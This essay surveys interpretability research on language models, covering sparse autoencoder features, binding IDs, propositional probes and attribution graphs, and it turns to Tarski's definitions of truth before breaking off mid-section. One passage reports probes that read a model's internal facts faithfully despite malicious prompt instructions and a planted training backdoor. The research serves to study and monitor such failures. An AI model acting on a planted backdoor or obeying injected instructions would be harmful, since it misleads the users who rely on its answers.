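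Scores also depend on which passages are used in the test. Suppose a label leads the judge to pick 90 per cent of the passages that activate a feature and, wrongly, 10 per cent of those that don't. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the label scores 0.9. But if the feature fires in only one passage in a thousand, the judge will pick 90 passages correctly and 9,990 wrongly out of 100,000 ordinary ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on randomly chosen fragments of text than on a mixture that included the most strongly activating ones, although the learned features still beat the baselines.

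The scores do reflect differences between networks, however. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a similar test to neurons in a network designed so that few are active at once. Labels for these neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an equally wide network without that restriction. Sparsity therefore made it easier to describe when a neuron fires.

### Predicting the output from the last layer

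In a language model's last step, the score for word k is uₖ·h, where h is the final activation and uₖ is the list of weights for that word. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities, as in a linear probe. *interpreting GPT*, an essay about OpenAI's GPT-2, therefore describes the final vectors as just the output scores in another form.

We can predict the model's output perfectly from its final activations. We could label the features "Paris comes next" and "Rome comes next", and the labels would be accurate, but they would explain almost nothing about why the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The prediction would succeed whether the model had stored facts about countries or had only counted which words tend to occur together, because either kind of model would compute its output by multiplying its final activations by a matrix.

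Interventions on the final activation also don't help much. If we change h so that the score for "Rome" rises above the score for "Paris", the model will output "Rome". On Woodward's account, this explains how the output depends on h. It doesn't explain how h depends on the prompt, which is nearly everything the model does. Predicting the output from middle-layer features is less trivial, since the model still has many calculations to do after that layer. But as a researcher moves towards the last layer, the output gets easier to predict and the prediction covers less of the computation.

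### Compositional labels for neurons

A label can combine several concepts. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied 512 neurons in a late layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where it was most active and compared them with regions that people had annotated with concepts such as "water" or "blue". They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the two sets of regions by the total area they cover together. If a neuron and a concept each cover 100 points and share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or about 0.11.

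Mu and Andreas then searched for formulas that combined concepts with "and", "or" and "not". For one neuron, "water" had an overlap of 0.14, "water or river" 0.15, and "(water or river) and not blue" 0.16. The best single concept for another neuron was "bullring", but a longer formula showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. On average, overlap rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, which still left most of the neurons' activity undescribed.

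These formulas are built from simpler concepts, but the network may not combine the same parts. Mu and Andreas define a good explanation as one that identifies the inputs for which a neuron activates. The network might respond directly to grey or green ripples, without separate detectors for water, rivers and blue. "(water or river) and not blue" is also logically equivalent to "(water and not blue) or (river and not blue)", so the two formulas pick out the same regions even though they describe different ways of combining the concepts. To find out whether the network follows either formula, a researcher would have to look for the intermediate steps, such as an activation for "water or river", and intervene on them.

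Mu and Andreas do describe one step of the mechanism. The neurons they studied feed directly into the output scores, so the weights show how much each neuron contributes to each answer. In a second network, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, they found a neuron that fires when the second sentence contains a verb such as "eating" or "sleeping". Its weight was 0.086 for "contradiction" and −0.083 for "follows". These weights show how the neuron affects the answer, but not how earlier layers produce its activity.

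### Features in random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether label scores depend on anything a network has learned. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers, which left the networks unable to predict text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the random networks, and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the original and random networks got similar scores. Scores were near chance only in a control that replaced a word's usual vector with fresh random noise each time the word occurred.

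A likely reason is that a random network still gives different words different activations. Many of its features fire on a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small", and a label that names the word predicts them very well. Features became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random ones. The average label score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high scores are not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, not that they find nothing.

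Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 directions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real models, each kind of autoencoder accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly the ones that occurred most often, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none.

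They also trained sparse autoencoders on real activations while keeping each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These did nearly as well as ordinary ones on the standard tests:

| Test | Ordinary training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

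The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because "close" allowed a cosine similarity as low as 0.8. A direction of length 1 could therefore gain a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting direction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variation accounted for fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Even so, a single feature from an autoencoder with fixed directions could predict a concept as accurately as one from an ordinary autoencoder, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both at one setting. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

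### Features that change with the dictionary

If a sparse autoencoder revealed the network's own parts, repeated training should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this instability among the method's known failures.

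Features also change as the dictionary, the learned set of directions, grows. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two ways this can go wrong. One is splitting, where several features divide one concept between them, and the other is absorption, where a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. With absorption, a feature for animals might not activate on the word "dog" because a feature for dogs already covers it. A researcher reading the list could then wrongly conclude that the activation contains no information about animals.

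Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) gives an example in which a larger dictionary hides compositional structure. A hypothetical network encodes an object's colour and shape separately, with three possible colours and three shapes. Six features would describe how it works, but a sparse autoencoder may learn nine, one for each combination.

The nine combined features give a lower loss. Suppose the directions r for red and s for circle have length 1 and are at right angles, so that a red circle produces the activation r + s. Two separate features reconstruct it with strengths of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for red circles, with the direction (r + s)/√2, reconstructs it with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the combined feature, even if later layers use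 colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, which Smith credits to Leo Gao, the autoencoder could learn one feature for every data point and so resemble the table of 10,000 sums.

A list of separate features doesn't show how the network binds them together. Chalmers observes that a list containing "kill" and "humans" could belong to the thought "Kill humans" or to "Don't kill humans".

A post from Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, describes the general problem as a confusion between features of the activations and features of the model. For example, a layer with ten neurons might approximate x² by a weighted sum of ten ReLU functions. The next layer uses only that sum, but the ten activations vary in other ways too, so one would have to look at the next layer's weights, not just the activations, to see that the sum is the part that matters. In a later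 discussion of the post, one of its writers accepted that this argument is not conclusive. It is still a reason to use information from more than one layer, as attribution graphs do.

### Comparisons with simple methods

Researchers have also asked whether sparse autoencoders are more useful than simpler methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a 2026 comparison of two ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. The simpler method takes the difference between the model's average activations in different languages and adds it to the activation. It scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same calculation with a sparse autoencoder's features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the features alone.

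The evidence on classification is mixed. In one study, classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features beat classifiers that used the activation at the last word. In another, the advantage shrank when the baseline was improved by combining activations from all the words. Neither a good nor a poor result on such a task proves whether the features play a part in the model's computation. The comparisons matter mainly because researchers had offered success on these tasks as evidence that the features were real.

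### The defence from steering

The best reply to these doubts is that researchers can use features to change what a model does. To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to an activation, replacing x with x + αdⱼ. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude's responses began to mention the bridge constantly. The feature's label came from the passages that activated it, so the label might not have predicted the effect of amplifying the feature. Its correct prediction is evidence that later layers respond to that direction, and a label score can't provide such evidence.

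Steering can mislead, though, because an intervention can change behaviour in the intended way by activating a normally dormant pathway, according to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). For example, suppose an activation has two parts, (p, q). The first is 1 for one kind of sentence and −1 for another, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is 0 on all ordinary inputs. Patching the component along the direction (1, 1)/√2 from an activation of (1, 0) into one of (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), which changes the output through q. This direction correlates with the type of sentence and controls the output when patched, but the model does not use it that way on ordinary inputs.

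Even when steering works through the model's normal pathway, it tests one feature's effect on the output and not the steps in between. We can know that strengthening a bridge feature makes the model mention bridges more often without knowing how the model identifies a passage as being about the bridge, or how it combines that feature with others to form a sentence.

### The strong feature hypothesis

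Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, accepts much of the evidence from steering. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak claim that some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions in its activations, but doubts the strong claim that all or nearly all of them do. If the strong claim were true, and people could understand each direction on its own, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

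One objection is that some variables matter only inside a computation. A program that repeats an operation keeps a counter of how many times it has done so. The counter's role is simple, but it may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network contained something similar, a labeller looking at the passages that activate it would probably find no pattern, and the feature would get a low score even though it was essential. A feature's role can also vary. Smith found features in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task, but their strongest activations elsewhere suggested something more specific.

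Smith's second objection is that a system can know something without having a feature for it. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls such knowledge tacit. A chess program may always move its knights correctly because of how its parts work together, with no activation that stands for the rule. Even if an activation did stand for the rule, something would still have to apply it. If applying a rule always required another explicit rule, the regress would never end.

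Even where a feature exists, finding it may only postpone the explanation. Suppose we ask how a network recognises Arabic and learn that it has an Arabic feature. This tells us something about how the network stores the information, but the label "Arabic" would suit two quite different features: one that fires on any letter of the Arabic alphabet and one that depends on grammar.

A reader of the essay replied that existing methods may be unable to tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true of features that people can't understand. Smith agreed that the hypothesis is hard to test, but said that if it were true, a sufficiently large and well-tuned sparse autoencoder should converge on one set of features. Smith knew of no evidence that this happens, even in artificial examples. TopK's near-perfect result with equally common directions is now such evidence, but Korznikov and colleagues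 built those activations from separate directions.

Smith still thinks looking for features is worthwhile, and much of Smith's work at the time consisted of doing so. An incomplete list of features can show that a model encodes something worrying, but it can't rule that out, because the list might omit a feature that the autoencoder didn't find or knowledge that the network holds only tacitly.

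## How parts combine inside language models

A sparse autoencoder might find the same features for dog, man and biting active in both "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". Also recording the word at which each feature fired would not be enough to tell who bit whom, because "It was the man that the dog bit" mentions the man first but describes the same event as "The dog bit the man". To work out the meaning from the features, a researcher also needs to know how the model combines them.

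### Concepts and propositions

Chalmers distinguishes between finding a system's concepts, such as "cat" or "election", and finding its propositions, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large". Only propositions can be true or false. On a standard view in philosophy, a proposition consists of concepts in a particular structure. A system can also take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as representing an earthquake as having happened or having an earthquake as its goal.

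Sparse autoencoders mainly find concepts. Chalmers accepts that a few features may stand for whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, but thinks it impossible for every proposition to have its own feature. With 1,000 names and 200 countries, a model needs 1,200 features for the concepts, but it would need 200,000 to cover every proposition of the form "x lives in y" and 999,000 to cover "x bit y" for pairs of different people. A model must therefore build most propositions out of concepts, and a sparse autoencoder's loss doesn't depend on how the model does this. Chalmers also sees no clear sign in the published work that these features capture attitudes such as goals and probabilities.

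### When activations are compositional

A network's representation of a sentence is compositional if it is a function of the representations of the parts and the way they combine. For parts a and b and a mode of combination m, this means that

r(whole) = C(r(a), r(b), m)

where r is the network's representation of an item and C is some fixed function. Adding the vectors for "dog", "bit" and "man" would satisfy the definition, but it would give the same result for both sentences, since order makes no difference to a sum. A network could avoid this by transforming each vector according to its role before adding. If the matrix A marks the biter and the matrix P marks the victim, then "The dog bit the man" becomes A·dog + bit + P·man, and "The man bit the dog" becomes A·man + bit + P·dog.

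The definition is too easy to meet if C can be anything, because C could be a table with a separate entry for every combination. A useful measure has to restrict C. Jacob Andreas proposed such a measure, called tree reconstruction error, in 2019. The researcher supplies a tree showing how each item's parts group together, and chooses a simple operation for combining vectors, such as addition. A computer then searches for vectors for the smallest parts that, when combined, best reproduce the network's representations. The error is the remaining distance between the combined vectors and those representations.

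Suppose a network represents a red square as 3, a red circle as 5, a blue square as 4 and a blue circle as 6. If red is 0, blue is 1, square is 3 and circle is 5, adding the colour value to the shape value reproduces all four numbers. If the blue circle were 10 instead, no values would fit exactly, and the values with the smallest total squared error would miss each of the four numbers by 1.

A low error shows that a particular set of parts and operation fit the representations, but the network may not have built them that way. A high error may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong operation. For example, if a network used the matrices A and P, plain addition would fit its representations badly, while an operation that allowed for roles would fit them perfectly.

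The choice of parts is also harder to justify for a network than for a sentence. Linguists can test whether words form a unit, for example by moving them. In "A man walked into the room", "into the room" can move to the front, but "walked into the" can't. Networks have no agreed equivalent of this test. Their meaningful parts might be neurons, directions, layers or something that runs across all of these, and no programmer chose them. Until we know which parts carry meaning, we can't check whether the meaning of the whole depends on them.

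Good performance doesn't show that a system builds the meaning of a sentence from its parts. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Zoltán Szabó, a child learns to use "Rain is falling" in the same circumstances as "It is raining", but does not understand "This apple is falling". The child has learned the sentence about rain as a single block, although it has meaningful parts. Researchers usually test for this with new combinations of parts. Brasoveanu and Dotlacil (2026), in *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained 140 networks of seven designs to turn sentences into representations of the conditions under which they are true. Designs of similar capacity did about equally well on easy tests. On the hardest test of new combinations, two older designs, which read one word at a time and use gates to control what they retain,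 did better than transformers, the design behind today's language models. Failing such a test is evidence against a fully compositional procedure, but passing it doesn't show which parts the network used.

### Binding IDs

Researchers can test a guess about a network's parts by intervening on them, for example by exchanging two parts and checking whether the model's answers change as the guess predicts. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) applied this idea to binding. In their main task, they told a model that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in.

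Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches a marker, which they call a binding ID, to both members of each pair. Alice and France get one ID, and Bob and Thailand get another. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's ID. They also proposed that the IDs are vectors which the model simply adds to its representations of the words:

activation at the k-th name = f(name) + b(k)

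activation at the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g depend only on the word, while b and c depend only on whether the pair comes first or second.

If this is right, replacing the activation at "France" with the activation at the first country in another text should make the model place Alice in that other country. This worked in LLaMA 30B, a language model from 2023. When Feng and Steinhardt instead changed the model's encoding of the words' positions, its answers barely changed, so position alone could not account for the binding.

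In a more direct test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the IDs without changing the words. They averaged the difference between second-place and first-place activations over 500 samples, which largely cancelled out the particular names and countries. They then added this average difference to the first-place activation and subtracted it from the second-place one. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text.

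| Exchange of IDs | Question about first person (%) | Question about second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Between the two countries | 0 | 3 |
| Between the two names | 0 | 1 |
| Both exchanges | 97 | 99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same size | 97 | 100 |

The best evidence for the theory comes from making both exchanges. Either exchange alone makes the model pair Alice with Thailand, but after both, Alice and France share an ID again. Damage to the activations could explain the wrong answers, but not why a second exchange corrects them.

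The IDs also carried over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs in texts with three pairs, where guessing would give 33 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 88 per cent with IDs from the same task, 80 per cent with IDs from a task about fruit, 71 per cent with IDs from one about coloured shapes, and 47 per cent with IDs from short biographies. Every sufficiently large model they tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, though they also found a question-answering task in which a model used another mechanism. Because they held the rest of the text's activations fixed, their experiments show how a model uses the IDs but not how it assigns them.

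### From bindings to propositions

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used binding to read whole propositions from a model's activations. They worked with Tulu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2, and texts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. They trained separate probes for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each probe compares an activation with one direction per possible value and returns the best match, or nothing if no match is good enough. A simple algorithm then assigns each country, job or food that the probes find to the name whose activation binds to it most strongly.

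To measure the strength of a binding, Feng and colleagues first erased the binding information in a text about two people by moving both IDs to their midpoint. The model then had to guess between the two countries, so the correct one got a probability of 0.5. Next they changed the activations at the names along a direction x and those at the countries along a direction y, and recorded the new probability of the correct answer, F(x, y). The matrix of second derivatives,

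H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF

shows which directions at the names work together with which directions at the countries. This method doesn't depend only on the IDs that happen to occur in the training texts, because it tests how the model responds to changes in any direction.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They scored the output with the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the text and the output divided by the number in either. If a text contains six propositions and the probes find five of them plus a false one, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. The probes came within 10 per cent of the score from prompting, which Feng and colleagues treated as an upper limit.

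They also tested the probes in three situations where models' answers tend to contradict the text: malicious instructions in the prompt, a backdoor planted during training, and gender bias. In all three, the probes' propositions were more faithful to the text than the model's answers were. A method that only predicted the answers would have repeated the errors and missed the correct information inside the model.

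Chalmers sees Feng and colleagues' method as a step towards propositional interpretability, because it uses the structure of propositions and doesn't need a separate probe for each one. But he calls it highly regimented and far from open-ended. The method infers the relation from the kind of attribute, so if "Carol" binds to "Italy", it outputs that Carol lives in Italy, even if the text says that she has just left. The measure of binding is also symmetric, so it could show that a dog and a man belong together but not which one bit the other. Feng and colleagues leave such roles, and changes over time, to future work.

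Tracking changes over time may need a different method. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes? (2026)* tested Llama 3.1 70B on texts about the changing contents of seven boxes. Probes could not consistently read the contents of all the boxes from the activations at the last word, whereas in Othello-GPT a probe could read the whole board from a single activation. A small model trained on one game may be a poor guide to how a general language model tracks a changing situation.

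### Three ways to find the answer

Binding experiments with only two or three pairs can make retrieval look simpler than it is. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compared three retrieval mechanisms on lists of up to 20 groups. In the positional mechanism, which was the usual theory, the model first works out which group the question is about, say the fourth, and then fetches the answer from the fourth group. The lexical mechanism looks for the group containing the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself. The model may need such a pointer for a question like "Who loves tea?" after reading "Tim loves tea", because it reads from left to right and so can't add information about tea to the earlier activation at "Tim".

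On an ordinary question all three mechanisms give the same answer, so no number of correct predictions could tell them apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of texts for which they would disagree after patching. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They patched the last activation from the second text into a run on the first:

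- If the activation carries a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second group of the original text.
- If it carries the word "Ann", the model should answer "ale".
- If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

The models used all three. With 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many other answers came from groups close to the right position, as if the model had only a rough idea of where to look. The other two mechanisms helped to correct this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula that gives each group i a score:

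Yᵢ = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups picked out by position, word and pointer. N is a bell curve centred on p, and it is wider for groups in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w₂ and w₃ also vary along the list.

They fitted the formula to part of their patching results for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and tested it on the rest. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, its predictions scored 0.95 on average. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. When the answer came first in its group, leaving out the lexical mechanism hardly changed the score, but leaving out the reflexive one lowered it from 0.95 to 0.69. This fits the argument about reading from left to right.

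The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's results, because "position" here means a group's place in the order of groups, and a binding ID can record that too. The formula predicts ordinary answers and also what happens when a researcher makes the three mechanisms point to different answers. But it treats each mechanism as a single term and leaves out the calculations that produce it.

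### Bindings that the model does not use

A model may also encode a binding that it doesn't use for the question at hand. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3 32B model 10,000 texts that each described eight characters. A probe on the activations in one character's description could read that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. The model encoded the two traits along largely separate directions, which they call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

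Bogdan and Lindsey patched each slot in shorter texts, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", to see what it does. Patching the information about Alice at her own words changed the model's answer to whether anyone on the list was tall. Patching the information about Alice at Bob's words, which is in the prior-entity slot, had almost no effect, although a probe could have read the answer there. The results were the same when the model had to name the tall character. But the model used the prior-entity slot to work out who came after Alice.

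Bogdan and Lindsey suspected that this would make models struggle with sentences that attach two bindings to one word, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." People can easily say what Bob prepares, but Qwen3 32B did barely better than chance, and several much larger models also made frequent errors. A model could score up to 75 per cent by storing one of the two bindings at each word and guessing the other, so a score in that range is not evidence of success. Most models got nearly everything right when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better on versions such as "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person's name can carry its own binding.

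Two leading commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly succeeded. Bogdan and Lindsey measured only the accuracy of the models' answers, so it is unclear whether these models use the prior-entity slot more fully or solve the problem another way.

### Two-step questions

In Feng and Steinhardt's task, the text never mentioned Paris, so the model had to find Alice's country and recall its capital. Similarly, to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model might go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Or it might reach the same answer through a direct association it has learned between Dallas, "capital" and Austin.

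In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined this example in Claude 3.5 Haiku using an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on a single prompt. They first replaced parts of the network with a trained substitute that approximates the same calculations using sparse features. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and removed the weakest links. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, and the Texas features combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both routes. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

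This is much better evidence than a list containing "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", because it shows which features affect which, and the intervention tests the intermediate step. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that Anthropic's researchers have found circuits this way for tasks as different as planning a poem and making a medical diagnosis. But the researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their original method also took as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step. Binding depends on that selection, so a graph could show that information about Texas reached the last word without showing why the model drew on it.

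Models do not always take the intermediate step. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Khandelwal and Pavlick studied questions of the form g(f(x)), such as the year a book's author was born, where x is the book and f(x) is its author. Models sometimes fail such questions even when they can answer each step separately. Using a larger model or one trained to reason does not reliably fix this.

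Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer by applying the model's last step to activations from earlier layers, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. The intermediate answer sometimes appeared before the final one, but in other cases they found no trace of it. Models tended to skip it when a single simple mapping connected the input vectors for x directly to the output vectors for the final answers.

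If a model skips the author, an explanation that goes from book to author to birth year will still predict its answer correctly. The explanation will have behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness. But the evidence for skipping is weaker than the evidence for the Texas step, because Khandelwal and Pavlick's method can detect an intermediate answer only if the model encodes it in roughly the same form as an output word.

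Facts stored in a model's weights can also combine in some ways and not others. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the edited fact could be used in further reasoning. But the edit did not carry over to prompts that started with the city, so "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower".

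### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers. The lowest is conceptual understanding, where a model has a feature that connects many descriptions of the same thing, such as different phrases for the Golden Gate Bridge. The next is state-of-the-world understanding, where the model connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, or tracks a changing Othello board. The highest is principled understanding, where the model replaces many separate facts with a procedure that produces them all.

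Their main example of principled understanding is a small network trained to add whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 55 + 71, the sum is 126, so the answer is 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Training penalised large weights, which favoured a compact method over a large store of memorised sums.

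By then the network was treating numbers as angles on a circle. For a frequency k, it represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, and combines two numbers with the formula

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the matching formula for the sine. Each possible answer c then gets a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. The circle takes care of the remainder automatically, because 126 steps end at the same point as 13. Nearby answers get similar scores at low frequencies, and some wrong answers score well at high ones, so the network combines five frequencies to single out the right answer.

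Researchers checked this account by removing the components of the proposed circuit, and separately by removing everything else. This let them track the memorised answers and the general method during training. A list of features for 55, 71 and 13 would not have shown the shift from memorised answers to the general method, because the network answered its training sums correctly both before and after it.

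Beckmann and Queloz don't count every general procedure as principled understanding. For example, an induction head is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, the induction head makes "Jordan" more likely after a later "Michael". It works for any pair of words, but it doesn't connect facts under a principle. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that higher tiers do not replace lower ones, so a large model may use a general circuit, stored facts and shallow shortcuts on the same task. The Dallas graph is consistent with this, since it has both a route through Texas and a direct link to Austin.

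## Truth definitions that are correct for every sentence

The small addition network answered its training sums correctly both before and after it acquired a general method, so no one could tell from those answers which method it was using. Logicians faced a similar problem in defining truth. In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski set a standard that requires only that a definition give the right result for each sentence. A definition that just lists sentences one by one can meet this standard, and so can one that works through each sentence part by part.

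### Tarski's standard

Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, starts from a single example. Any acceptable definition of truth must imply that

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

This is a T-sentence. It is informative, though it looks empty, because its left side names a sentence and its right side describes snow. The difference is easier to see with two languages: "La neve è bianca" is true if and only if snow is white. Tarski regarded each T-sentence as a partial definition of truth that explains what the truth of one sentence consists in. He called a definition materially adequate if it implies the T-sentence for every sentence of the language. Any two materially adequate definitions agree about which sentences are true, just as two explanations of a network with perfect behavioural faithfulness agree about its outputs.

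Tarski also required the definition to be formally correct. It should have the form "For every x, x is true if and only if …", with the gap filled in without using the word "true". He wanted to avoid other undefined words about language too, such as "refers", so that the definition would explain truth in terms that were already clear.

Defining truth for a language within that same language can lead to a contradiction. If L is the sentence "L is not true", its T-sentence is "L is true if and only if L is not true". Tarski concluded that a language that obeys ordinary logic can't have names for its own sentences, the word "true", and all the T-sentences together. He therefore defined truth for one language, the object language, in another, the metalanguage. The metalanguage needs a name for every sentence of the object language, a translation of each one, and the vocabulary of logic.

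### A list and a recursive definition

A toy object language has two Italian names, "Anna" and "Carlo", and two predicates, "dorme" (is asleep) and "canta" (is singing). English is the metalanguage. A name followed by a predicate is a sentence, which gives four simple sentences. We can make further sentences by putting "non" (not) in front of a sentence, or by joining two sentences with "o" (or) and adding brackets.

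Suppose at first that a sentence can contain only one "non" or one "o". There are 4 simple sentences, 4 with "non" and 4 × 4 = 16 with "o", which makes 24. We can define truth by going through them. A sentence x is true if and only if

- x is "Anna dorme" and Anna is asleep, or
- x is "Anna canta" and Anna is singing, or
- x is "Carlo dorme" and Carlo is asleep, or
- x is "Carlo canta" and Carlo is singing, or
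- x is "non Anna dorme" and Anna is not asleep, or
- x is "(Anna dorme o Carlo canta)" and Anna is asleep or Carlo is singing,

and so on for the other 18. To derive the T-sentence for "Carlo canta", we put that sentence in place of x. It matches only one line of the list, so all the other lines are false, and "Carlo canta" is true if and only if Carlo is singing. The list is therefore materially adequate. Tarski had no objection to such definitions where they were possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions*, one of the four examples in his 1933 paper was a list for a finite language.

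The list grows quickly when "non" and "o" can apply to sentences that already contain them. A second round of combining gives 604 sentences, and a third gives 365,424. With no limit on the number of rounds, there are infinitely many sentences. Sher's *Truth, Logical Structure, and Compositionality* quotes Tarski's point that the list would then need infinitely many words, so nobody could write it in any language.

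A recursive definition avoids this by defining truth for complex sentences in terms of simpler ones. For the toy language, five rules are enough. S and R stand for any sentences.

1. "Anna" refers to Anna, and "Carlo" refers to Carlo.
2. "Dorme" applies to whoever is asleep, and "canta" applies to whoever is singing.
3. A name followed by a predicate is true if and only if the predicate applies to the person the name refers to.
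4. "non S" is true if and only if S is not true.
5. "(S o R)" is true if and only if S is true or R is true.

For example, by rule 4, "non (Anna dorme o Carlo canta)" is true if and only if "(Anna dorme o Carlo canta)" is not true. By rule 5, that holds when neither "Anna dorme" nor "Carlo canta" is true. By the first three rules, that means Anna is not asleep and Carlo is not singing. The same rules give the T-sentence for every other sentence, however long.

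If the language gains a third name, "Maria", rule 1 needs one more entry, while the list would grow from 24 sentences to 48. Sher argues that a recursive definition is better than a list because it shows the principles on which a sentence's truth depends, and not only because it is finite.

Rules 4 and 5 contain "true" on both sides, so they don't yet have the form that Tarski required. Logicians have a standard way to fix this. Only one way of sorting all the sentences into two groups, the true and the untrue, obeys all five rules. We can therefore define a true sentence as one that belongs to the first group in that sorting.

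### Quantifiers and satisfaction

Rules 4 and 5 work because the larger sentences are made of smaller sentences. This is no longer so once the language contains quantifiers, such as "for all x". For example, "For all x, (x dorme o x canta)" means that everybody is asleep or singing. Removing "For all x" leaves "(x dorme o x canta)", which is neither true nor false because x doesn't refer to anybody. A rule therefore can't define the truth of the whole sentence by the truth of this part.

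In arithmetic, we can replace x with each name in turn and count the whole sentence as true if all the results are true, because every whole number has a numeral to name it. This method can fail in the many languages that don't have a name for everything they can describe. Suppose Anna is asleep, Carlo is singing, Maria is awake and silent, and there is nobody else. If the language has no name for Maria, "x is asleep or singing" is true for both names, but "Everybody is asleep or singing" is false.

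Tarski's solution was to define a more general relation, satisfaction, and use it to define truth. An assignment pairs each variable with an object, as if the variable were a temporary name for it. F and G stand for expressions that may contain variables.

- An assignment satisfies "x dorme" if and only if the object it pairs with x is asleep.
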